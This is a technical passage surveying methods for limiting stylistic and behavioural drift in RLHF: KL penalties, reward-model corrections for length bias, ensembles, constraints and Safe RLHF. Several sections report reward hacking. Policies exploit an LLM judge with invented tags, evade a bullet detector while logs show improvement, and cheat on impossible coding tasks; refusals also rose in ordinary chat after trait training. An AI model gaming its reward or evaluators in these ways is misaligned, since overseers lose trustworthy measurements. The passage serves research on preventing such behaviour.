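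The KL penalty made no difference or lowered accuracy when a mechanical check supplied the reward. With a judge, the larger model did far worse than before training unless something restrained it. The unrestrained policies had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, the kind of unlikely text that a KL penalty discourages.

Other recent results are mixed. Shah and colleagues found that a β of 0.005 stabilised training when the samples came from an outdated copy of the policy. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), varying β from 0 to 0.05 made almost no difference to translation quality, probably because the team trained only a small set of added weights. *ARMOR* (2026) concluded that the penalty couldn't make long runs both stable and productive. At β = 1, the penalty discouraged every departure from the reference, whether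 good or bad.

Nearly all of this work measures accuracy or reward, so it doesn't show how much tone, layout or hedging would have drifted with and without the penalty. One exception is *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), which found that the sentiment of summaries varied less as β rose. That could mean a stronger penalty kept sentiment as uniform as it was in the starting model's summaries, so the starting value of a property may not be the one a team wants. For length, the most direct test is still Singhal and colleagues' tripling of the coefficient, which helped substantially on only one of three datasets.

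### Averaging weights with the starting model

A team can also pull the model back after training by averaging its weights with the starting model's:

new weights = (1 − λ) · starting weights + λ · trained weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty partly reduced the loss of earlier abilities, but averaging preserved much more of them for the same gain in reward.

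Averaging takes little compute to tune, because one finished run yields a model for every λ, whereas each β needs its own run. But it is no more selective than the penalty, and the comparison covered lost abilities, not style. A property may not move in proportion to λ, so a team has to measure several blends. If none of them works, the team can distill from an earlier model, as Raj and colleagues did, though this takes more compute.

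### Choosing β by measurement

Published coefficients are a poor guide, because their effect depends on the scale of the reward and on the code. A short sweep is more reliable:

1. Find out which estimator the code uses, where it puts the penalty, and whether the logs give KL per token or per response. At 500 tokens, 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats per response.
2. Use the forecast from the starting model's scored samples to see roughly at which β each property begins to move.
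3. Run short training runs at four or five values of β, each about three times the last, with the same prompts and seed. Include zero if the reward is a mechanical check.
4. At each checkpoint, record the reward, the KL from the original model, every property on the list, and a measure of quality that doesn't use the training reward.
5. Plot each property against quality. If the runs trace the same curve, β is only acting as early stopping, and it is simpler to pick a checkpoint. If the curves separate, choose the β with the least drift at the quality required.
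6. Repeat the chosen setting with at least two more seeds.

| Sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Reward and KL keep rising while independent quality is flat or falling | β is too small |
| Entropy collapses early, or odd symbols and tags appear | β is too small |
| KL stays near zero and neither reward nor quality improves | β is too large |
| Lowering β raises quality and leaves the properties where they were | β is too large |
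| A property moves a long way at every β that allows useful learning | The change is too cheap for a KL penalty to stop |

In the last case the team has to change the reward itself, or limit that property directly.

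## Correcting the reward model

If no reward gap remains, the optimiser has nothing to amplify. Developers can try to remove the gap by changing the comparisons, the reward model's structure or the scores it outputs, or they can combine several reward models and hope that the errors cancel. Most of this work concerns length, which is easy to measure, and some of it tests the reward model without training a policy against it.

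### Changing the comparisons

The simplest correction for length bias is to drop or reweight preference pairs until the longer answer is preferred in half of them. This worked well for Singhal and colleagues on one of three datasets. Balancing uses only lengths and labels, so it treats padding and useful detail alike.

Counterfactual pairs change one property and keep the content fixed. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built them in three steps:

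1. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was longer, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites kept the meaning and changed the length, while others kept the length and made the content worse.
2. A reference reward model compared each original pair, then compared it again with the length difference removed. If its preference flipped in more than half of the rewrites, they marked the pair as length-biased. About 47% of pairs met this test.
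3. For a marked pair in which the longer answer A had beaten B, they trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer A to an equally long version with worse content.

They then used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on the corrected reward model. Its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the uncorrected model, and its answers were 45% shorter. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because a policy trained with their version of an older method, ODIN, wrote equally short answers but had a win rate of only 12.2%.

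The reward model's own scores are much less impressive. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. It also scored only 51% on the first version of RewardBench, a general test of labelled pairs. The correction removed the model's strong preference for long answers, but the model could rank answers by little else, so it is unclear why the policy improved so much. The new labels may also be wrong, because they came from flipping a reward model's preferences and no person checked whether B was better.

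*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a method that corrects for many properties at once by adding pairs of responses to the reward model's training data. In some pairs, one response is a version of the other with a single aspect of quality, such as accuracy, improved or damaged, so that the reward model learns to respond to that aspect. Other pairs are matched with a question that neither response answers and labeled as ties. Because neither response is a better answer, the tie teaches the reward model to ignore any remaining differences in style, without anyone having to list them in advance.

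It takes many ties to correct the reward model. Suppose annotators choose bulleted answers 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5, and the team adds one tie for every such comparison. If the reward model treats both kinds of pair alike, it will fit an average preference of 56%, a gap of about 0.25. The reward model may also learn to ignore style only when an answer is off-topic. Pairs of relevant answers with the same content but different styles would test for this.

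### Separating quality from length inside the model

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trains their sum to predict annotators' choices. Extra loss terms increase the length output's correlation with token count and reduce the quality output's. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output alone.

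The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The team also trained 7-billion-parameter policies on the corrected reward model, using PPO and a related algorithm. GPT-4 rated them above policies trained on an ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up, and eight students agreed at the three lengths they compared.

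The reward model still tended to score longer answers higher, although its correlation with length was near zero. Its accuracy was 82.4% when annotators had chosen the longer answer and 45.4% when they had chosen the shorter one. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the quality output was higher for the longer answer in about 73%. This is possible because the loss measures correlation across different prompts, not between answers to the same prompt.

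Separating quality from length also causes problems when the user asks for a particular length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* by adding length instructions to the training prompts. Their response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model compares two prompts for the same response. For example, a 120-word answer should score higher under "use at most 150 words" than under "use at most 50 words". Because the response is the same in both cases, the model can't get the comparison right by favouring long text and can only do so by using the length instruction.

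Cai and colleagues found a severe problem in ordinary reward models. When they replaced each prompt with an unrelated one, a model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still picked the preferred response 60.6% of the time, compared with 63.0% with the right prompt. Always picking the longer response would have scored almost 60%. They report that their method reduces length bias and improves adherence to length instructions, both in reward models and in policies trained with DPO.

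### Correcting the scores afterwards

A team that can't retrain its reward model can score many responses, fit a curve that predicts the score from length alone, and subtract the prediction from each response's score. A straight line may fit poorly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

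Suppose the undeserved bonus is 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and stays at 2 points after that. A straight line fitted to lengths spread evenly from 0 to 300 tokens has a slope of about 0.005. After subtracting this line, a 100-token answer still scores 1.2 points more than an equally good 20-token answer. An equally good 300-token answer scores 1 point less than the 100-token one. Both comparisons are wrong even though the overall correlation with length is now zero.

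Their method, FiMi-RM, uses the curve to correct the reward model during training. It starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network to predict that model's scores from length. It then alternates between updating the network and updating the reward model, which is trained both to predict annotators' choices and to make its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Annotators chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The second column is calculated from the published accuracies.

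| Reward model | Accuracy | Picks the longer answer | Win rate after DPO, length-controlled | Tokens after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 65% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 70.5% | 64% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 63% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 57% | 62.2% | 174 |

The reward model FiMi-RM picked the longer answer about as often as people did and lost almost no accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested it with DPO and best-of-8 but not PPO, which would have optimized harder against it. They also question whether reward should be uncorrelated with length, since people often want detail.

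Another approach removes a property from the reward model's activations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations for verbose correct answers and for concise ones, took the difference as a direction, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. Across five reward models, the mean absolute correlation between score and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Best-of-64 selection then gave better length-controlled win rates with four of the five, but they didn't train a policy.

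The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging but failed for sycophancy. When deleting an "agreement" direction made the reward models less likely to favor responses that endorsed users' mistakes, it also made them less likely to favor agreement with users who were right, or did some other harm. Agreement seems too closely tied to correctness for one direction to separate them.

A reward model can also give some formats a bonus that comparisons don't reveal. If every response has the format its prompt asked for, such as an advertisement or a technical article, no pair shows which format suits which request. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues describe a reward model that ranked a technical article above the advertisement the user had asked for. They add an output that estimates the average score for each prompt, and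 subtract that estimate from each response's score. With this change, the advertisement ranked first. Subtracting the same number from every response to a prompt can't reorder them, so the new ranking must come from the extra loss used to train that output.

### When a longer answer deserves its score

In the question about when to leave for a 17:40 train, suppose the warning about tickets is worth 1 point and the reward model also gives an undeserved 0.01 points per token. A line fitted to the four scores below has a slope of 0.0225 per token, more than twice the true bias, because the useful warning also makes the answer longer.

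| Answer | Tokens | Deserved score | Reward model's score | After subtracting the fitted line | After subtracting the true bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bare, padded | 60 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.75 | 0 |
| With warning | 60 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1 |
| With warning, padded | 100 | 1 | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1 |

Removing all correlation with length halves the complete answer's lead over the bare one. The padded answer with the warning then scores the same as the bare answer, although it would help the traveller more. If the sample contained only the two unpadded answers, the fitted line would pass through both points and the warning would add nothing to the corrected reward.

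Comparing the bare answer with its padded version gives the true bias, 0.4 points for 40 tokens. If the rewrite keeps the content fixed, a counterfactual pair like this provides information that fitting a curve to ordinary responses cannot.

Some current reward models show signs of overcorrection. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct one, with the correct answer written either concisely or at more than twice the length. Several recent models, trained on data curated to discourage verbosity, picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose. An older model had the opposite bias.

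### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, usually by taking their mean or median. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

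Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining. In best-of-64 summarization, the selected summary beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separate-pretraining ensemble. PPO policies trained on the separate-pretraining ensembles also produced better outputs at a given KL divergence.

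But those policies still drifted wherever the ensemble members agreed. The share of assistant answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length, but became shorter and dropped numbers when the reward was for factual consistency. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so an audit of the labels would not have revealed an imbalance to correct.

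Averaging reward models doesn't remove a bias they share, because an ensemble's reward gap is the mean of its members' gaps. Five models that each have a gap of 0.5 make an ensemble with a gap of 0.5. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help when the models agree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, optimisation converges to the policy that suits their biased average.

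Ensembles of reward models should work better against drift in emoji use, where reward models disagree, than against drift in bold text, where most agree. Ensemble members trained on different preference data would be more likely to disagree than members that differ only in their random seeds.

### Whether optimisation moves to another shortcut

Correcting one property can make another drift. The covariance rule shows how. If the correction subtracts a points per token from the reward r, the covariance for any other property g becomes

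Cov(g, r − a · length) = Cov(g, r) − a · Cov(g, length)

If g is more common in short answers, its covariance with length is negative, and the correction makes g more common. This can happen even if the reward model gives no credit for g.

The most direct experiment is in *Reward Bias Substitution* by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model, using either no length penalty or a penalty at one of two strengths, with four seeds per setting.

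| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of that confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a team that tracked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the correction a success.

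The strongest penalty subtracted 0.08 points per token. If hedged answers are 15 tokens longer than blunt ones, the penalty puts them a further 1.2 points behind. The experiment doesn't show whether confidence rose for this reason or because the policy shifted to exploiting a preference for confidence already in the reward model. A run with the length penalty and a constant reward in place of the reward model's score would help separate the two explanations. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that the model needed for TriviaQA.

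The shift doesn't affect every property. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people who described a dispute in which other readers had judged them at fault. Responses that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter, which suggests that a length penalty would encourage such responses. But in the GRPO runs, the rate at which the model changed its answer, a different measure of sycophancy, did not change significantly.

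Other evidence comes from reward models or best-of-N selection. For example, OffsetBias preferred lists more strongly after retraining. Lamparth and colleagues also retested a curve-subtraction method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues on five reward models. On chat prompts, the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. The method failed to remove the original bias, so this result doesn't show a shift to a new one. Some of the testers had also developed the competing method of deleting directions.

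No score computed on a fixed test set can show what effect a correction to the reward model will have, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the test set, reward and correction the same and changes only the starting model. Depending on that model, the correction works without side effects, works with them, shifts the drift to another property or lowers quality. In a survey of 30 published corrections, none was reported with enough detail about the resulting policies to rule out a shift. One GRPO experiment with one reward model shows that shifts can happen, but nobody knows how common they are.

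### A check to run before training

Testing a corrected reward model on held-out pairs can reveal a bad correction with little compute. The pairs should use new prompts and, if possible, a different rewriting model from the one that made the training pairs. Both versions in each pair should also be rewrites. Otherwise, the reward model may pass by detecting the rewriter's style.

| Pair | Result to look for |
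|---|---|
| Same content, plain and padded | Average score difference near zero |
| Incomplete answer and a longer, complete one | The complete answer still scores clearly higher |
| Wrong answer and a correct one, concise or verbose | Equal accuracy for both styles |
| Answers that meet and break a length instruction | The one that meets it scores higher |
| Same content with a hedge, list or emoji added | No larger difference than before the correction |
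| User's suggestion right and wrong | More correction of mistakes, with no loss of agreement when the user is right |

A few pairs aren't enough. If score differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of their mean is 0.07 with 200 pairs and 0.7 with two. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) has built-in tests of this kind, with one to three pairs per property. On these pairs, a Skywork model penalised confidence and formatting while ArmoRM rewarded both, but a larger set could easily overturn that contrast.

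The team should score every pair with the old and new reward models, then divide the difference between the pair's two scores by that model's typical spread of scores within a prompt. Otherwise, a correction that only halves every score would seem to reduce the bias. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so the bias returns when someone lowers β to restore the lost learning.

If the pairs look sound, the next step is to run best-of-N with both reward models on samples from the starting model and measure length, confidence, agreement and the other listed properties in the winners. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with a second starting model from a different family. A small N can still miss rare high-scoring samples, so the team should do a short training run before committing to a full one.

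## Adding reward terms and constraints

A team can keep a flawed reward model and counteract its biases by adding another term to the objective. The Brier term for stated confidence, the language term for Indian scripts and Rufus-Air's length penalty all work this way. Any such term needs a detector that runs during training, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Fixed weights

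The simplest objective is a weighted sum:

total reward = r + w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + …

Reward gaps add in the same way, so a team can predict the effect of a new term from samples it has already scored. In the bullet-point example, subtracting a penalty w from the reward for bulleted answers reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.5 − w. The table shows the resulting share of bulleted answers, from a starting share of 30%.

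| Penalty | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 31% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.55 | 29% | 11% |

A 10% error in the penalty hardly changes the share at β = 1, but at β = 0.04 a penalty that is 10% too small doubles the share, and one that is 10% too large cuts it by almost two thirds. Few teams know a reward gap accurately enough to avoid errors of this size.

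A weight that works early in training can also be wrong later, because the gap changes with the policy. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that the best weights depend on the length of the run. They trained one policy with fixed weights and another with adaptive weights for three times as long as their tuning runs, and the adaptive one was more stable.

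Weights also fail when one objective is much easier than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that a model often maximises the easy reward whatever its weight. They propose making the easy reward conditional on the hard one, for example by rewarding brevity only when the answer is right. This improved the prioritised objective more than a larger weight did.

Strict conditions can leave the policy with too little to learn from. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a driving planner on a score that drops to zero after any serious violation. On real scenes, the planner ended at 0.61, below its starting score of 0.65. When they treated the violations as constraints with adaptive weights, the planner reached 0.77.

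### How GRPO changes the weights

If a team adds its reward terms together before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, each term's influence depends on how much the other terms vary in that group.

Suppose a right answer gets 1 point and using bullets loses 0.05. If four answers in a group of eight are right, and two of the right ones and two of the wrong ones have bullets, then bullets lower an answer's advantage by 0.1. If all eight are right and four have bullets, only the penalty makes their rewards differ, and bullets lower the advantage by 2, or 20 times as much. As the model gets more prompts consistently right, a penalty that was meant to be small comes to dominate the updates.

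Adding the terms before normalising also hides differences between groups. In an example from Liu, Dong and colleagues, two responses are each scored on two terms worth one point each. A group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* therefore normalises each term within the group before adding them, then rescales the whole batch. In the bullet example, the penalty has the same effect in both groups before that last step. On a tool-use task, omitting the division by the standard deviation instead matched GDPO's gains in correctness, but the format reward failed to converge.

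### Attributes and rubrics

Some reward models already combine several terms. ArmoRM (2024) predicts separate scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and a small network sets their weights for each prompt. Designers can see which attributes produced a score, but this doesn't remove preferences for properties that nobody named, such as ArmoRM's strong preference for bold text.

A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and a language model judges whether a response meets each one. Rubrics can cover properties that a simple program can't detect, such as whether an answer admits a gap in its evidence. Chang and colleagues used a rubric judge in Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, where scores on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 63.8 to 77.8. They saw no serious exploitation of the judge at that stage. They attribute this to the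 task, which was close to what the model already did and so left little room for exploitation.

The way a reward combines its criteria affects drift. If each of ten criteria is worth 0.1, adding a paragraph that satisfies one more criterion earns 0.1, regardless of the paragraph's length. This would explain why optional criteria lengthened Rufus-Air's answers, while a reward that required every condition shortened them.

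### Constraints and the multiplier

A constraint sets the level that a property may reach, and training finds the weight. To keep the average of a property g at or below a limit d, the policy maximises

E[r] − β · KL − λ · (E[g] − d), with λ ≥ 0

This expression is called a Lagrangian, and λ is its multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured average of g − d))

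The step size η controls how quickly the multiplier λ changes. Suppose the limit on bulleted answers is 30%, β is 1, η is 2 and λ starts at zero. A batch contains 41% bulleted answers, so λ rises by 2 × 0.11 to 0.22. Bulleted answers now lose 0.22 points each, which narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.28. If the policy adapts fully, their share falls to 36%. The next update raises λ to 0.34, and the share falls to 33%. The multiplier approaches 0.5, the penalty that cancels the gap, even though nobody measured the gap. If the share fell below 30%, λ would shrink.

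The same step size would be too large at β = 0.04. The first batch would be almost entirely bulleted, so λ would jump to 1.4 and bullets would disappear. λ would then fall to 0.2 over two updates, and most outputs would be bulleted again. Real policies adapt gradually between updates, which makes these swings smaller, but strong optimisation still requires small steps.

The choice of normalisation matters here too. Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to shorten their solutions to school maths problems, with minimum rates for correctness and valid formatting. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

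| Method | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints, terms added before normalising | 120 | 73.1% |
| Constraints, terms normalised separately | 257 | 88.7% |
| Constraints with PPO | 328 | 89.1% |
| *GDPO*, no constraints | 127 | 76.8% |

The two constrained GRPO versions differed only in when they normalised, yet one lost over 15 points of accuracy while saving 137 tokens. Implementing a constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that it will affect optimisation to the intended degree.

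### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of a multiplier for language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which treats helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators ranked responses on each quality independently and labelled each response as safe or unsafe. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when giving one overall preference. The team fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the safety data, with positive costs for harmful responses. They then maximised the reward subject to a limit on the average cost.

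Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the later rounds also added new annotations and prompts from deliberate attacks on the model.

A comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the constraint itself. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than Safe RLHF's. Under the exact solution with a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to Safe RLHF's final multiplier would give the same policy. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from finding that weight or from adjusting the weight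 during training, and a finer sweep of fixed weights might have narrowed the difference.

A limit on the average cost allows individual failures. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one seriously harmful response with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero. Girgis and colleagues use yes/no costs, so their limit applies to the rate of violations. Even then, a policy could meet a 30% limit on bullets by using them in every answer to three prompts in ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version designed to meet it with high probability.

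These methods are harder to run than ordinary reward fine-tuning. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable because it requires fitting two models and updates the policy and multiplier together. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining by weighing reward against the constraint while the model generates text.

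### Stopping each reward where it stops helping

A constraint can also limit a reward that is useful only up to a point. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. Instead of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity.

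When they maximised either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak a proxy point. The two points depend on each other, so they fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and used its maximum. They then compared several objectives:

- maximise the weighted rewards, but keep each one at or below its proxy point;
- stay as close as possible to the starting model while each reward reaches at least its proxy point;
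- stay as close as possible to the starting model while each reward equals its proxy point.

The last version finished slightly ahead of the second, and both beat ordinary PPO. The plain cap did worse than either, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable optimisation. Capping a reward is therefore less reliable than training the policy to reach a target with as little change as possible. The target also has to be accurate, since moving both thresholds up or down by 10% reduced final quality.

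The experiment used a small model and automatic measures of quality, which were needed to find the proxy points. In practice, a team would need occasional human ratings instead. Moskovitz and colleagues made the search more efficient by looking for the thresholds within a single run. The multiplier updates may also need adjusting for other rewards. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a learned reward model, the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. Replacing the smooth function that bounded them with simple clipping fixed this.

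Average results over a run can also look better than the final model's. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the successive policies and multipliers, but a team releases a single checkpoint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates to make the final policy converge.

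### The smallest penalty that prevents a rise

Sometimes the target is the level the starting model already had. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty for this case, with agreement with a user's false belief as the property. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. That policy results from subtracting a penalty from every agreeing response:

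λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(r/β) of responses with and without the property. If the reward already makes agreement rarer, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty brings the rate of agreement back exactly to its starting level. It lowers the reward of every agreeing response by the same amount, so the relative probabilities among agreeing responses are the same as under ordinary training, as are those among correcting responses.

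In the bullet-point example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.5/β), so the penalty is β × 0.5/β = 0.5. This penalty gives bulleted and plain answers equal scores, which restores the share to 30% at any β.

The penalty does depend on β when scores vary within each group. In the earlier example with rare high-scoring bulleted answers, no penalty is necessary at β = 1. At β = 0.25, the formula gives a penalty of 0.85. This keeps the rate of bullets at 30%, but the content of the bulleted answers still changes, with 98.5% of them now of the formerly rare kind.

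A separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation and may not generalise, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the average agreement rate steady, though the rate can still drift on some prompts. Suppose two prompts each start with 50% agreement and have reward gaps of 0.8 and 0.2. At β = 1, a shared penalty of 0.5 keeps the average at 50%, but agreement rises to 57% on the first prompt and falls to 43% on the second.

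Shapira and colleagues proved these results but did not test the penalty in training. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. No experiment has measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of training's benefits than a cruder one. The penalty can't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. It is measured in reward points, so under GRPO it cancels the gap only if the code combines the penalty with the reward before normalising.

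### Fooled detectors and other costs

A policy can avoid a detector's penalty without changing in the intended way. Suppose a program detects 90% of bulleted answers but misses those with an unusual bullet symbol. The team applies the correct penalty of 0.5 to the detected answers, and β is 0.1.

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets, caught | 27% | 5% |
| Bullets, missed | 3% | 82% |
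| Plain | 70% | 13% |

In the training log, bullets fall from 27% to 5%, while their true share rises from 30% to 87%. Agreement is even harder to detect, because a response can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating it. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against an agreement detector risks exploiting its errors. A second detector can reveal this problem if it is kept out of the reward and checked against human readings at each checkpoint.

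A term can also achieve its aim but make something else worse, as the length penalty tested by Lamparth and colleagues did and the language reward used by Raj and colleagues may have done. Adding a constraint for each side effect helps only with side effects someone has noticed, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's goblins at the start.

### When rewarding some traits improves others

Drift through shared weights can also be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether rewarding good conduct in some situations improves it in others. They generated conversations in 12 domains to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had a rubric for the trait it tested. The team replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations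 and compared the result with a run that used the full standard mix and the same amount of computation.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, by 9.1 percentage points on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three regressions. Two further runs help to explain the result:

- **Same conversations, different reward.** With rewards for general helpfulness and instruction following, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Trait rewards had improved seven of them, so the conversations alone weren't responsible.
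- **Health conversations only.** This model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. When given coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the baseline.

The second result is better evidence that unrewarded behaviour improved, because on the surface cheating on code has little in common with medical advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the evaluations may still depend on the same underlying honesty as the training conversations. The gain was also smaller on realistic inputs, averaging 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used data from real traffic.

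Refusals also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The extra refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when neither model refused. But teams using trait rewards should track this side effect, since refusals nearly doubled in ordinary conversations. The evaluations measure conduct, so they give no reason to expect trait rewards to also stop answers from growing longer or gaining bullet points.

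### Choosing a control

The choice depends mainly on whether the team can detect the property in fresh outputs and whether it knows what level it wants.

| Can the team detect it? | Is there a target? | First choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A limit or range, such as 150–250 tokens | Constraint | Unstable multiplier, or an average that hides bad cases |
| Yes | The starting model's level | Minimal penalty, or a constraint at that level | Existing faults remain |
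| Yes | Only a direction, such as fewer stock phrases | Small added term, conditional on quality | Over-correction |
| Only by comparing edited pairs | No difference in score between the two versions | Corrected reward model | Another property drifts instead |
| No, or nobody has thought of it | None | KL penalty, or an earlier checkpoint | Mild habits still grow |

Some cases don't fit the table neatly. When the reward is a mechanical check, there is no reward model to correct, so the team can improve the check, add a reward term or add a constraint. If a property drifts on prompts that the reward never scores, a penalty on the training prompts may miss it, so the team should add some of the affected prompts to the training mix. A penalty on agreement needs a detector that accounts for whether the user is right, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who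 are correct.

Teams can also combine these controls. Safe RLHF uses both a constraint on harm and a KL penalty, which discourages strange text that the cost model doesn't detect. When combining controls, teams should add them one at a time in short runs to see what each one changes.
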